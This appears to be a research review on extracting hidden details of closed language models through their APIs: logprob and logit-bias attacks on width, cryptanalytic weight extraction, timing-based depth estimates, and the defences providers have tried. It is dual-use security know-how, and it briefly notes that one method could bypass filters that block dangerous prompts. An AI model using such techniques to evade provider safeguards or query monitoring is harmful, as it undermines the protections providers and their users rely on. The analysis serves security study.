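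The note also has a positive finding, a way to detect a nonlinear step beneath the final layer. The toy's hidden states form a curved 8-dimensional surface that takes 40 dimensions to contain, just as a circle is a one-dimensional curve that takes two. The singular values reveal only the 40. Khilar counted the directions in which small neighbourhoods of hidden states spread out and got 7 to 8, close to the true amount of content. In a control model without the nonlinear block, the two counts were nearly equal, at 62 and 64, so a large gap between them indicates such a step. In this toy the gap even gives the number of neurons, because 40 is the 8 dimensions of content plus one for each of the 32 neurons.

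This arithmetic is unlikely to work as neatly for a commercial model, where dozens of layers bend the surface and the hidden states fill nearly the whole width. Khilar also points out that researchers already knew that trained networks have a low intrinsic dimension, so finding one in a closed model would reveal little about its design.

### Networks that outsiders have recovered in full

An outsider can recover every layer of some networks from their outputs. The best-studied of these networks use ReLU neurons, which compute a weighted sum of their inputs and replace negative results with zero. A ReLU network's output is made of straight pieces joined at kinks, and each kink marks a point where some neuron switches on or off.

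The network f(x) = 3·ReLU(2x − 4) has one input and one neuron. Its output is zero up to x = 2 and then rises with a slope of 6. An outsider can use the kink and the slope to work out that f(x) = 6·ReLU(x − 2), which is the same function, but can't tell that the 6 came from weights of 2 and 3. Like the order of the neurons, this choice of scale doesn't change the function.

Rolnick and Körding (2019), in *Reverse-Engineering Deep ReLU Networks*, proved that the idea extends to deep networks. With several inputs, the kinks form surfaces. A first-layer neuron's surface is flat, while a later neuron's surface bends wherever it crosses that of a neuron in an earlier layer. The bends reveal which neurons come first, and their angles reveal the weights between them. If the surfaces of connected neurons cross, this determines the depth, the widths and all the hidden layers' weights, up to order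 and scale, apart from rare exceptions. If one neuron is always off when another is on, the weight between them may have no effect, much like the unused weights in Khilar's toy. In small experiments, Rolnick and Körding recovered the first layer of networks with up to four layers, and the second layer of two-layer networks.

A year later, Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov (2020), in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models*, made the approach far more efficient. They measured how sharply the output bends at a point:

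$$\frac{f(x+\epsilon) + f(x-\epsilon) - 2f(x)}{\epsilon}$$

This is zero on a straight piece and 6 at the kink in the example. Repeating the measurement in many directions gives a neuron's incoming weights up to scale. Once the first layer is known, the attacker can remove its effect and start on the second. The team extracted a digit-recognition network with about 100,000 parameters in under an hour, using roughly 3 million queries. The copy's outputs never differed from the original's by more than about 0.00000003. But the team assumed that the attacker knows the architecture, can submit any real numbers as input, and receives complete outputs from a network running at 64-bit precision.

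Researchers have since relaxed some of these assumptions. Shen, Chen and colleagues (2026) recover the depth and widths along with the weights in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Networks Without Known Architecture Assumption*. They guess a layer's width, run part of the attack and look for signs of a wrong guess. If the guess is three too high, for example, the weight vectors recovered for the next layer end in exactly three zeros. Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov had considered ReLU the only assumption their attack couldn't drop. But Asselineau, Derbez and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks with Non-Linear Activations* that smooth activation functions offer no effective protection either.

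The attacks that work on ReLU networks are still far from working on transformers. Carlini and colleagues listed the obstacles in 2024. The worst is probably that a language model takes tokens as input, because the ReLU attacks change the input by tiny amounts and tokens are discrete. Attention, normalization and residual connections (the steps that add each result back to the vector) also break the existing methods, and APIs return numbers with limited precision. Size is another obstacle. *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Isolated Bias-Free GLU Feed-Forward Blocks by Antipodal Separation* (2026) mentions a ReLU network of 1.2 million parameters among earlier successes, and LLaMA 65B is about 54,000 times larger. That paper attacks a kind of block found inside transformers, but in isolation from the rest of the model.

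All of these obstacles make a transformer's inner weights hard to calculate, but they don't show that the weights are unidentifiable. The ReLU results are a good reason not to assume that they are.

### When equal outputs force similar hidden states

If two independently built models give identical probabilities for every token after every possible text, their weights may still have nothing in common. But Roeder and colleagues proved that the models' final hidden states must be linear transformations of each other if the models have the same width and satisfy a diversity condition.

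Diversity means that the hidden states for different texts point in d independent directions, and that the differences between rows of W do too. The second condition requires a vocabulary of at least d + 1 tokens, which language models easily exceed. GPT-2, for instance, has about 50,000 tokens and a width of at most 1,600.

The proof is short. For two tokens a and b, the difference between their logprobs is (w_a − w_b)·h(x), where w_a and w_b are their rows of W and h(x) is the hidden state after text x. The second model gives the same probabilities, so its own rows and hidden state must give the same number. Choose d pairs of tokens, and put the differences between their rows into the columns of a matrix L for the first model and L′ for the second. Then

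$$L^{\top}h(x) = L'^{\top}h'(x) \quad\Rightarrow\quad h'(x) = A\,h(x), \qquad A = (L'^{\top})^{-1}L^{\top}$$

The matrix A is the same for every text. Diversity ensures that suitable pairs exist and that the inverse does too.

This proof does not depend on how either model computes its final hidden state. One model could be a transformer with 30 layers, and the other could have 100 layers or not be a transformer at all. Perfectly matching outputs tightly constrain how the final hidden states are related, but they do not constrain the earlier computation.

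In *All or None*, Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues (2024) show what happens without diversity or equal widths. Suppose someone adds a third entry to the four-token model's hidden state and a column of zeros to W. The new entry can be any function of the text, because the zeros remove it from every logit. Marconato and colleagues prove that models with identical outputs must agree, up to a linear transformation, on the part of the hidden state that affects the probabilities. That part has the same number of dimensions in every such model. This number is the effective width, which the rank of the centred logits measures.

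Researchers who study what models represent can often use a linear probe, a simple linear formula, to read a fact from the hidden state, such as whether a text is in English. The theorem implies that if the probe depends only on the part of the hidden state that affects the output probabilities, then under the paper's conditions such a probe works either in all models with those outputs or in none.

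A customer could even check some facts about a model's geometry from its logprobs. Researchers have noticed that the difference between the vectors for "easy" and "easiest" is often parallel to the difference between "lucky" and "luckiest". Within the part of the space that affects the outputs, this is true exactly when a single number β satisfies

$$\log\frac{p(\text{easy}\mid s)}{p(\text{easiest}\mid s)} = \beta\,\log\frac{p(\text{lucky}\mid s)}{p(\text{luckiest}\mid s)}$$

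for every text s. Nobody can try every text, but a few thousand varied ones would be a serious test.

### Why nearly equal outputs are not enough

Two separately trained models never match exactly, and Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025) show in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* that these results may not hold when the outputs differ even slightly. They measure the difference with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average logarithm of the ratio between the two models' probabilities, taken over tokens drawn from the first model. It is zero when the models agree exactly. For any positive value, however small, there are two models whose divergence is below it but whose hidden states have no linear relation.

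Two models can give the same answer almost every time yet arrange their tokens quite differently, because they can rank the unlikely tokens differently. Suppose both models give "Paris" a probability of 99.99% after "The capital of France is". In each model, the hidden state lies between the vectors for "Paris" and the second most likely token, which is "Lyon" in one model and "banana" in the other.

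Nielsen and colleagues build such pairs by shuffling the token vectors and moving the hidden states so that each text keeps its top token. They then lengthen the token vectors, which pushes the top token's probability towards 100%:

| Length of token vectors | KL divergence | Linear similarity of hidden states (maximum 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.8866 | 0.0006 |
| 9 | 0.0369 | 0.0004 |
| 18 | 0.0001 | 0.0010 |

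These models are artificial, but the team also trained the same image classifier twice. One version placed trucks between cars and ships, and the other placed them between cars and horses. The two had almost the same test loss but a linear similarity of only 0.55. This evidence is limited because their outputs weren't close, with a KL divergence of about 1.1. Each classifier also had to fit ten kinds of object into two dimensions, which makes odd neighbours likely. In tests on synthetic data, wider networks were more similar across training runs, so large language models may differ less than the worst case allows.

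A different measure of closeness restores the guarantee. In *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2026), the researchers compare centred logits, which give unlikely tokens as much weight as likely ones. They prove that if the logits are close enough, the final hidden states must be close to linearly related. A small KL divergence implies close logits only if no token's probability falls below some floor τ, and even then the bound is

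$$d_{\mathrm{logit}}^2 \;\le\; \frac{4(\log\tau)^2}{\tau}\; d_{\mathrm{KL}}$$

With a floor of one in ten billion, the multiplier is about 21 trillion, so the bound is useless in practice. The same team trained student models to imitate a teacher. Students trained to match the teacher's probabilities by KL divergence could lose concepts that a linear probe could read from the teacher, while students trained to match its logits preserved those concepts better.

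This makes even a few logprobs valuable to an API customer. If the API returns logprobs for unlikely tokens, the customer can immediately see the difference between "Lyon" and "banana". A customer who sees only text would need tens of thousands of sampled tokens to notice any difference between the models if the KL divergence between them were 0.0001.

All of this concerns the final hidden state. Nielsen and colleagues describe identifiability for earlier layers as an open problem.

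### Low rank across whole texts

One can treat the model as a single function from texts to probabilities and look for structure in that function, without working backwards through the layers. Golowich and colleagues do this with large tables of logits, which pair the beginnings of texts with possible continuations. If such a table has a low rank, a short list of numbers for each beginning is enough to predict the model's response to every continuation.

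In the tables the researchers measured, the singular values shrink according to a power law: the i-th is roughly proportional to i^(−α). If α is above 1/2, a fixed number of directions is enough to approximate a table of any size to a chosen quality, but if α is below 1/2, the number needed grows with the table. The researchers found an α of about 0.54 for OLMo-7b, an open model, and about 0.37 for a smaller OLMo model before any training.

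An exponent of 0.536 is only slightly above 1/2. Taken literally, it means that capturing 90% of the squared variation in an unlimited table would take a fixed but very large number of directions, in the tens of trillions.

A second experiment is more persuasive. The researchers expressed a target prompt's row as a weighted sum of rows for unrelated prompts, some of them nonsense. They then generated a continuation of the target by querying the model only on the unrelated prompts and adding up the logits with the same weights. Over 15 tokens, the total KL divergence from OLMo-1b's real predictions was 4.95, compared with 6.55 for a checkpoint from the end of the model's first training stage and 17.56 for the model when given only a short piece of the prompt. The weighted sums therefore captured much of how the model responds to the target. The researchers warn that someone could use the method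 to bypass filters that block dangerous prompts.

The low rank is a property of the model's behaviour as a whole, and an outsider with logits can measure it. It reveals much less about the model's circuits, the groups of attention heads and neurons that carry out particular steps. Golowich and colleagues prove that the models with an exactly low rank in this sense are the same as those that an input switched affine network can express. This is a simple recurrent design, without attention or a stack of layers, that keeps one vector and updates it with a linear rule chosen by each new token.

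They also give an efficient method for learning such a network from logit queries, which is impossible in the worst case from sampled text alone. Real transformers are only approximately low rank, so the copy would also be approximate. Even a copy that reproduced every output would compute them the way a recurrent network does, with none of the original's attention heads.

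## What can still be inferred when APIs show less?

Finding a model's width requires logprobs for thousands of tokens under thousands of prompts. In early 2024, customers could collect them by using logit bias to push one token after another into the short list of logprobs that an API returned. Providers can stop this by removing one of these options, but honest customers use them too. Even an API that returns much less still reveals some information about the model.

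### Possible defences and what they cost

The simplest defence is to remove logit bias, but Carlini and colleagues point out that developers use it to hold a model's output to a fixed format, or to steer a model much as extra training would. A provider could instead offer a block list, which would let customers ban tokens but not raise or lower a logit by a chosen amount. This would preserve some of the legitimate uses and stop the original attack.

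A provider could also keep both logit bias and logprobs but refuse any request that uses them together. This would inconvenience only customers who need both at once. OpenAI did something similar in 2023, when it stopped customers from combining logprobs with an option that echoed the prompt.

But this defence only increases the number of queries the attack needs. A customer who sees only text can raise a token's bias until it overtakes the model's top choice, and the bias this takes equals the gap between the two logits. In the "Paris" example, "located" becomes the top choice once its bias passes 2. The best version of this search needs 3.7 queries per logit, compared with a quarter of a query when the API returns five logprobs. Finding a width of 4,096 takes about 17 million logits, so the customer would need about 62 million queries instead of 4 million.

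Tightening both options doesn't close the gap either. Suppose an API returns only the top token's logprob, and the only bias it accepts is −1. Lowering the logit of "located" by 1 makes "Paris" slightly more likely, and its logprob rises from −0.408 to −0.349. If y is the top token's logprob before the change and y′ is its logprob afterwards, the probability of the lowered token t is

$$p_t = \frac{e^{\,y-y'} - 1}{e^{-1} - 1}$$

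which gives 9% for "located", as it should. This attack is less precise, at about 6 bits per logit compared with 23 for the best method.

Adding noise to the logits would hide the drop in the singular values, but it would make logprobs less useful for judging a model's confidence. A provider could also limit the number of logit-bias queries for each prompt, so that nobody can collect d logits for it. The limit can't depend on the true width, or it would reveal that width. Because an attacker could spread the queries over many accounts, the provider would also have to pool the query histories of all its customers. Carlini and colleagues warn that pooling them creates a serious privacy risk. Software that looks for suspicious queries avoids that risk, but attackers can often evade such software.

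The remaining defences change the model. A provider can add dummy columns to W and feed them random numbers that are large enough to look like real dimensions but small enough to barely change the predictions. Carlini and colleagues used this method to make GPT-2 Small, which has a width of 768, appear to have a width of 1,024. An outsider would still learn an upper limit on the width.

A more thorough fix would replace the final layer with two layers and a nonlinear step between them. The first layer's output would have to be wider than the vocabulary, so with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens the last matrix would have more than 10 billion entries, compared with 410 million in the earlier example. That matrix alone would be larger than Llama 3 8B, and customers would presumably pay for the extra computation.

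### What providers changed and what they return now

Carlini and colleagues don't describe in detail how OpenAI and Google changed their APIs in 2024, but developers noticed one of OpenAI's changes that March. The API had begun to return logprobs calculated before the customer's bias was applied, so a bias still changed the text but no longer brought new tokens into the list of top logprobs. Customers could otherwise use a bias to force an unlikely token and read its original logprob, but OpenAI prevents this by returning a placeholder value of −9999 for tokens outside the top 20.

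Later accounts differ on what customers can still do. Finlayson and colleagues wrote in their 2025 paper on signatures that OpenAI's Completions and Chat Completions APIs let a customer find any token's logprob through logit bias. The same year, Microsoft, which sells OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud service, listed logprobs, logit bias and temperature among the options that reasoning models don't support. In July 2026, Ellis and colleagues wrote that most providers had withdrawn logit bias and now gave the logprob of only one token per position. Yet an autumn 2026 version of OpenAI's reference page for chat completions, which covers GPT-6 Astra, still includes logit bias and up to 20 logprobs.

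Much of this conflict arises because the statements are about different models. The reference page describes every option the endpoint has and warns that support differs between models, especially for reasoning models. OpenAI's guide to GPT-6 tells developers to remove logprobs and temperature whenever reasoning is on. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol can't run without reasoning, so they never return logprobs. Customers can turn reasoning off in GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, which implies that these models return logprobs when it's off. The guide doesn't mention logit bias.

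An API's behavior can also differ from its documentation. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, customers tested the GPT-5 series in 2026. With reasoning off, GPT-5.1, 5.2 and 5.4 all returned the logprob of the chosen token. Asking GPT-5.2 or 5.4 for the top two or more logprobs caused a server error, although a later request to GPT-5.4 for the top 20 succeeded.

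As of early 2026, the frontier models from Google and Anthropic didn't return logprobs. Google's older Gemini 2.0 models had returned up to 20.

The models in the original experiments are also being retired. OpenAI scheduled GPT-4 and most of the remaining GPT-3.5 Turbo versions for shutdown on October 23, 2026, after which outsiders can't repeat the measurements on them.

### Numerical precision from 20 logprobs

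Even a short list of logprobs contains a trace of the number format in which the model stored its logits. *Extracting Model Precision from 20 Logprobs* (Zhang, Rando and colleagues, ICLR 2026) shows how to identify that format.

Computers can store only certain numbers, and formats with fewer bits have wider gaps between those numbers. Just above 1, neighbouring numbers are about 0.0000001 apart in the 32-bit format FP32 and 0.0078 apart in BF16, a 16-bit format common in AI. In the 8-bit FP8 formats, the gap is 0.125 or 0.25. If a model computes its logits in BF16, every logit is a number that BF16 can store. The software then converts the logits to logprobs by subtracting the same constant from each, usually in FP32, so the results no longer match the numbers BF16 can store.

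The method looks for a constant that moves them all back. In one of the team's examples, adding 3.137399 does it:

| Token | Reported logprob | Logprob plus 3.137399 |
|---|---|---|
| line break | −1.012399 | 2.125 |
| " I" | −2.371774 | 0.765625 |
| " You" | −3.793649 | −0.65625 |
| " It" | −4.059275 | −0.921875 |

Apart from tiny rounding errors, all four numbers in the last column are multiples of 1/256 and lie on the BF16 grid. Adding 3.13 would turn the first logprob into 2.117601, which is not on that grid.

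Trying all of the more than 4 billion FP32 numbers as the constant would take hours. But if the logits are in BF16, the first one has only 65,536 possible values. Each value implies one candidate constant, and checking the candidates against the other logprobs quickly rules out the wrong ones, so the search takes milliseconds. The program starts with the coarsest format and stops at the first one that fits. The chance that 20 BF16 logits would all land on an FP8 grid by accident is around 1 in 10³⁰.

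More than one constant can work. Subtracting another 1/64 from every number in the last column also gives four BF16 numbers. This doesn't matter for identifying the format, because the program only checks whether any constant fits. The check requires several logprobs from the same position, since a single one can always be shifted to a BF16 number.

The team first tested the method on GPT-Neo-125M, a small open model, after rounding its logits to different formats. The method's main weakness was that it mistook one kind of FP8 for the other 11% of the time. The team then sent 100 simple prompts to each of ten commercial models. They found FP32 logits in GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4, GPT-4 Turbo and two Gemini 2.0 models, and BF16 logits in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, including the smaller versions of both. For every model, at least 97 of the 100 prompts gave the same result.

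The BF16 results are stronger evidence than the FP32 results. It is extremely unlikely that 20 logprobs would repeatedly fit a coarse grid by chance. But the program reports FP32 whenever no coarser format fits. If a provider computed BF16 logits and then rescaled them in FP32, the grid would vanish and the program would still report FP32. No provider has publicly confirmed any of these results.

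The format of the logits also doesn't show whether a provider has quantized a model's weights, because a model with 4-bit weights can still compute its logits in BF16. The method could help detect a change in how a provider runs a model, but the provider could prevent this by adding a little random noise to the logprobs.

### Width from one logprob at a time

The rank method needs a table of logprobs for the same tokens under every prompt. Without logit bias or a list of top tokens, the customer sees a logprob only for the token the model chooses. Ellis and colleagues get around this in the first half of a method called NightVision by sampling each prompt many times. With enough samples, some tokens appear under every prompt, and their logprobs form the table.

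When a prompt makes one next token very likely, such as "Paris", the model will almost never produce the thousands of unlikely tokens required. The researchers therefore look for prompts that spread the probability over many tokens. They start with random five-character strings drawn from scripts and symbols such as Latin, Arabic, Braille and emoji. A search program keeps the strings that give the top token the lowest probability, then changes one character at a time to lower it further. The researchers also set the temperature to 2 to flatten the probabilities. With one such prompt, the higher temperature reduced the combined probability of the 100 most likely tokens from 68% to 14%.

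They collect 20,000 of these prompts and sample each up to a million times. The resulting table has a row for each prompt, a column for each token, and many gaps. A program repeatedly deletes the row or column with the largest share of gaps until no gaps remain.

A calculation shows why this takes so many samples. If a model gave all v tokens equal probability, the expected number that appear at least once under each of D prompts, after N samples per prompt, would be

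$$v\left(1-\left(1-\tfrac{1}{v}\right)^{N}\right)^{D}$$

With 20,000 prompts and a vocabulary of 100,000, this reaches 4,096, the minimum for a model of that width, only after about 870,000 samples per prompt. Real probabilities are less even, which worsens the problem, but removing the prompts that cause the most trouble helps.

The last step is also harder than before, because the singular values in NightVision's table decline smoothly instead of dropping sharply, so the researchers have to look for a bend in the curve. For OLMo 3 7B, their program narrowed the search to between 3,585 and 4,730, then found a bend very close to the model's true width of 4,096.

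Ellis and colleagues tested the method on 32 open models, with widths from 576 to 4,096. The estimated widths were off by 23% on average. Four estimates were exactly right, and 12 of the 32 were within 10%. The average error was 9% for the mixture-of-experts models. The worst errors, between 49% and 64%, were on dense models, which use all their parameters for every token. The researchers suspect that they collected too few samples for the hardest models, which would tend to make the estimates too low.

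An average error of 23% is too large to identify a design. If the true width were 8,192, an estimate could easily be 6,300 or 10,100, and several plausible widths fall in that range. The average error also seems higher for larger models. For a group of models with 4 billion to 30 billion parameters, the researchers estimated it at about 40%, even with their largest budget of roughly 800 billion tokens. Commercial flagship models are probably even larger.

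The queries use between 10¹¹ and 10¹² tokens per model, with a median of about 4 × 10¹¹. OpenAI's *Flagship models* price list from autumn 2026 gives an input price of $0.20 per million tokens for GPT-5.6 Luna, so the median would cost about $80,000. For GPT-5.6 Sol, at $4 per million, it would cost $1.6 million. These figures treat every token as input, but about one in 40 is output, which costs more. Including the higher output price would add roughly $10,000 for Luna.

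A customer might be able to pay much less than Ellis and colleagues estimate, because they count the prompt again for every sample. OpenAI's chat endpoint has an option to return up to 128 answers to the same prompt. If Luna accepted that option and OpenAI charged for the prompt only once per request, the bill would fall to about $13,000. The customer would still need 10 billion samples, and a provider might well notice tens of millions of requests made up of random symbols.

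According to Ellis and colleagues, NightVision uses 12 to 190 times as many tokens as a version of the logit-bias attack. This comparison favors NightVision in two ways. It counts only the tokens NightVision needs to get within 30% of the true width, while the logit-bias attack usually finds the width almost exactly. It also assumes that the logit-bias attack measures the whole vocabulary, although slightly more than d tokens are enough. For the two 7-billion-parameter OLMo models, correcting only the second problem would increase the ratio from 33 to roughly 800.

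The researchers tested only open models, which they ran themselves without a commercial service's filters, rate limits and changing hardware. They describe a single logprob as the least information that modern APIs provide, but GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol return no logprobs, so NightVision's first half can't run on either model. It might work on cheaper models with reasoning turned off, such as GPT-5.6 Luna, if they also accept a high temperature. The second half uses response times to estimate depth and parameter count.

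### Token rankings without probabilities

An API could hide every probability and still show the order in which the model ranks its tokens. This order also depends on the final layer, which can rule out some orders. In the four-token model, A's logit is always halfway between those of C and D, so A always ranks between them and only 8 of the 24 orders can occur.

In *Token Rankings are Unforgeable Language Model Signatures*, Finlayson, Grivas and colleagues (2026) found that full rankings reveal an approximate version of the final layer. Their method is the same as the one for logits, except that they replace each logit with the token's position in the ranking and subtract the average position. The singular value decomposition then gives the width and an estimate of W in unknown coordinates, as before.

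It works because tokens whose logits rise and fall together also tend to move up and down the ranking together. If the logits follow a joint normal distribution, the correlation ρ between two tokens' logits depends only on the correlation ρ_S between their positions:

$$\rho = 2\sin\!\left(\frac{\pi\rho_S}{6}\right) \approx \frac{\pi}{3}\,\rho_S$$

The approximation holds when the correlations are small. Correlations between positions are then nearly proportional to those between logits, which have the low-rank structure that the softmax bottleneck imposes. The argument also assumes that every token's logit varies by about the same amount from text to text. When the researchers checked real hidden states, the normal distribution was a rough fit, but the assumption of equal variation held well for most tokens.

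A test on Pythia 70M, a small open model with a width of 512 and a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, gave a fairly good estimate of the model's final layer, which improved with more rankings. The method worked better on artificial, normally distributed hidden states than on hidden states from real text. Even in the artificial case, the error fell so slowly that an almost perfect copy of the layer might need an exponential number of rankings. The same rankings can also help identify a model, and the estimated layer is much too rough to produce rankings that would pass as that model's.

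Short rankings reveal far less. The researchers repeated the attack using only the top k tokens and treating all the others as tied. Their benchmark was the final layer of another Pythia model, trained on a slightly different version of the same data. The stolen layer matched the real one less closely than this benchmark did until k reached about 16,000, which is roughly a third of the vocabulary and far more than a top-20 list provides. For an OLMo 3 model with a width of 4,096, the top 4,096 tokens weren't enough to beat a similar benchmark. These results only show that one method fails with short rankings, and a better one might need fewer tokens.

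Replacing logit bias with a block list could still expose the model's ranking of tokens. A customer who can always see the model's top choice could ban it, ask again, and repeat until they had the whole ranking, as Finlayson and colleagues mention in a footnote. A limit on the number of bans would largely prevent this. When Carlini's team did its work, OpenAI let customers change the logits of at most 300 tokens per request, and the same limit on bans would reveal only the top 301.

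If an API returns only sampled text and accepts no biases, a customer could try to estimate the probabilities by counting tokens. Estimating a probability of 1 in 100,000 to within about 1% would take a billion samples, and the rank method needs thousands of prompts. Reasoning makes the problem worse because the model writes a different hidden chain of thought each time, so the first visible token comes from a different hidden state in each sample. Counting would average many probability distributions, and the logarithm of that average generally doesn't lie in the model's image. Even unlimited sampling of GPT-6 Astra's visible answers wouldn't produce the table that the rank method needs.

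## How well can depth and parameter count be estimated?

Models of the same width can differ enormously in size. These four open models, all from the collection that Ellis and colleagues studied, have a width of 2,048:

| Model | Layers | Total parameters | Parameters used per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 16 | 1.24 billion | all |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 36 | 3.09 billion | all |
| OLMoE 1B-7B | 16 | 6.92 billion | 1.28 billion |
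| Qwen 3 30B-A3B | 48 | 30.5 billion | 3.4 billion |

The largest model has about 25 times as many parameters as the smallest. Part of the gap comes from depth, since every extra layer adds weights, but most of it comes from the mixture-of-experts design of the last two models. Each of their layers has dozens of small neural networks, called experts, instead of one. Qwen 3 30B-A3B has 128 experts per layer and uses 8 for each token, so its active parameters (last column) are only about a ninth of the total.

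Finlayson and colleagues estimated gpt-3.5-turbo's parameter count from its width, which they had guessed was 4,096. They noted that most known transformers of that width have around 7 billion parameters, and that unusually narrow or wide models often perform worse. They concluded that gpt-3.5-turbo probably had about 7 billion active parameters, but warned that the total could be much higher if it was a mixture of experts. Dense models do seem to follow this pattern. Those of width 4,096 in Ellis and colleagues' collection have between 7.3 and 9.7 billion parameters.

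An outsider who also knew the depth L could do better. With the proportions of Llama 3 8B, the formula that Ellis and colleagues use for total parameters comes to roughly

$$P \approx 2vd + 13\,L\,d^2$$

The first term covers the final layer and the equally large matrix that turns input tokens into vectors. The second covers the layers in between. For Llama 3.1 8B, which has 32 layers, this gives 1.05 + 6.98 = 8.03 billion parameters, which is correct. For Qwen 3 30B-A3B it gives 3.2 billion, which is close to the number of active parameters but only about a tenth of the total. So an estimate based on the exact width and depth can still leave out most of the parameters in a mixture-of-experts model.

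### Depth from response times

The second half of NightVision, Ellis and colleagues' method, estimates depth by timing the model. A model first processes the whole prompt, a stage called prefill, and then writes its answer one token at a time. The researchers send long prompts and ask for a single token, so that prefill takes up nearly all of the response time. They model that time as

$$T \approx \beta\,L\,\ell^2 d + \alpha$$

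where ℓ is the length of the prompt in tokens, β converts arithmetic into seconds, and α covers fixed delays.

The square comes from attention, where each token draws on all the earlier ones, so doubling the prompt roughly quadruples the work. The rest of the layer processes each token separately, so its work only doubles. The formula works only once attention dominates, which requires long prompts. The researchers estimate that this happens at about 16,000 tokens for Llama 3.1 8B.

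They find β by timing models of known depth. They then time the target at many prompt lengths and measure how steeply the time rises with ℓ². If the target has the same width as a 32-layer reference model and its time rises 1.5 times as steeply, it should have 48 layers.

The slope gives only the product of depth and width, so the depth and parameter estimates both depend on the width estimate from NightVision's first half. If that width is 20% too low, the depth estimate will be 25% too high. The parameter count grows with Ld², where L is depth and d is width, so its estimate will be about 20% too low.

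When the method was given the true width, its estimates of depth and parameter count were off by about 53% on average for models with more than 3 billion parameters. Some estimates were much closer, such as those for Qwen 2.5 7B, which were off by 16% for depth and 14% for parameter count. With the estimated width, the average error for parameter count was about 65%. Below 3 billion parameters, errors often exceeded 100%, probably because attention doesn't dominate the response time of such small models. The estimates were also poor for Granite 3.0 8B, which accepts only 4,096 tokens, too few for the long prompts the formula needs.

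The timing itself is cheap. Ellis and colleagues budgeted 10 million tokens for it, which would cost about $40 at GPT-5.6 Sol's input price, and found that using more tokens barely helped.

An outsider mainly lacks β, because it depends on the chips, the software, the numerical precision and how the provider divides the work. If a provider split a model across twice as many chips and nearly halved its response time, the model would look about half as deep. Ellis and colleagues transferred a calibration between two kinds of NVIDIA chip, with an average error still around 50%, but they did so by timing other models on the target's platform. They also ran each model on a single chip and sent one request at a time, whereas a commercial service handles many customers at once.

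The formula fails for some designs. Qwen 3.5 replaces many of its attention steps with a kind whose compute doesn't grow with the square of the prompt length, so it needs its own β. With GPT-6 Astra, the wait for the first visible token would include the time spent on hidden reasoning.

### Size from rare facts

A model's size can be estimated from the facts it knows, a method that doesn't depend on the provider's hardware. Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, starts from the observation that a model can't work out by reasoning that the town of Eliot, Maine, was founded in 1810, so it must have stored the date. Specifying one year out of about 500 plausible ones takes about 9 bits, and Li cites earlier experiments in which models stored roughly 2 to 4 bits per parameter. A model that knows more such facts should therefore need more parameters.

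This argument gives a valid lower bound, but the bound alone is too low to be useful. If all 1,400 of Li's questions had 9-bit answers, storing them would take at most about 6,300 parameters. The estimates in the billions come from comparing the model's score with those of models of known size, which requires assuming that the questions are a fair sample of everything the model has stored.

The number of bits a model stores per parameter also depends heavily on the training setup. In *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026), small transformers that memorized random labels stored at most only about 0.8 bits per parameter, though their capacity could be higher.

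Li's questions fall into seven tiers of 200, ranging in difficulty from the capital of Norway to the country that contains Tadekho Hill (Canada). Li set the boundaries between tiers using six models of increasing size. A question belongs to the third tier, for example, if the third model answers it correctly and the second doesn't. GPT-5 wrote most of the easy questions. It couldn't write hard ones reliably, because a model can't write questions about facts it hasn't learned, so Li took the hard ones from the database Wikidata and from the publication records of computer scientists. Another model, Gemini 3 Flash, grades the answers, and the final score A is the average over the tiers.

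Li then fitted a line through the scores of 93 open models, with N standing for total parameters in billions:

$$A = 0.159\,\log_{10} N + 0.242 \quad\Rightarrow\quad N = 10^{(A - 0.242)/0.159}$$

The fit is good, with size accounting for 91% of the variation in scores (R² = 0.910). But the models range from 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters, and over so wide a range, a high R² is compatible with large errors for individual models. When Li left out each model in turn and predicted its size from the others, the median error was a factor of 1.48. Predictions were within a factor of two for 72% of the models and a factor of three for 86%. The method estimated Nemotron 70B at about 490 billion parameters and Llama 4 Scout, which has 109 billion, at about 18 billion.

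For mixture-of-experts models, total parameters predict the score better than active parameters do (R² of 0.67 against 0.41). This makes sense if every expert stores facts, whether or not a given token passes through it. It also makes the method a useful complement to timing, because the score can reflect weights that the Ld² formula misses.

Li's 90% band extends by a factor of about 3.2 in each direction. For some closed models it looks like this:

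| Model | Score | Central estimate | 90% band |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 82.6% | 4.7 trillion | 1.5 to 15.1 trillion |
| Claude Fable 5 | 80.5% | 3.5 trillion | 1.1 to 11.2 trillion |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79.5% | 3.0 trillion | 0.94 to 9.6 trillion |
| GPT-4.1 | 77.2% | 2.2 trillion | 0.68 to 6.9 trillion |
| Grok-4 | 76.6% | 2.0 trillion | 0.62 to 6.3 trillion |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 61.9% | 236 billion | 74 to 753 billion |

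The top of each band is about ten times the bottom. The true uncertainty is even wider for the largest models, because Li has almost no open models above 1 trillion parameters to calibrate against.

### Why refusals and guesses matter so much

The line is shallow, so a small change in score causes a large change in estimated size. One extra percentage point raises the estimate by about 16%, and five points double it. Anything besides knowledge that moves the score by a few points can therefore obscure the differences in size that Li wants to measure.

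Refusals often make a model look smaller than it is. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 72.6% and its successor, Claude Sonnet 4, scored 51.1%, which on Li's line is a fall from 1.1 trillion parameters to 49 billion. But Sonnet 4 declined to answer 85% of the fifth-tier questions, compared with 15% for the older model, and a refusal earns no points. Li attributes most of the gap to refusals and treats the estimates for such cautious models as lower bounds. Refusals also affect the estimates for Claude Opus, so the drop in its central estimate without reasoning, from 1.3 trillion parameters for version 4.6 to 236 billion for version 4.8, doesn't show that Anthropic shrank the model.

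Reasoning can have a similar effect. It raised DeepSeek V4 Pro's score by 17.3 points, enough to multiply the estimate by 12.

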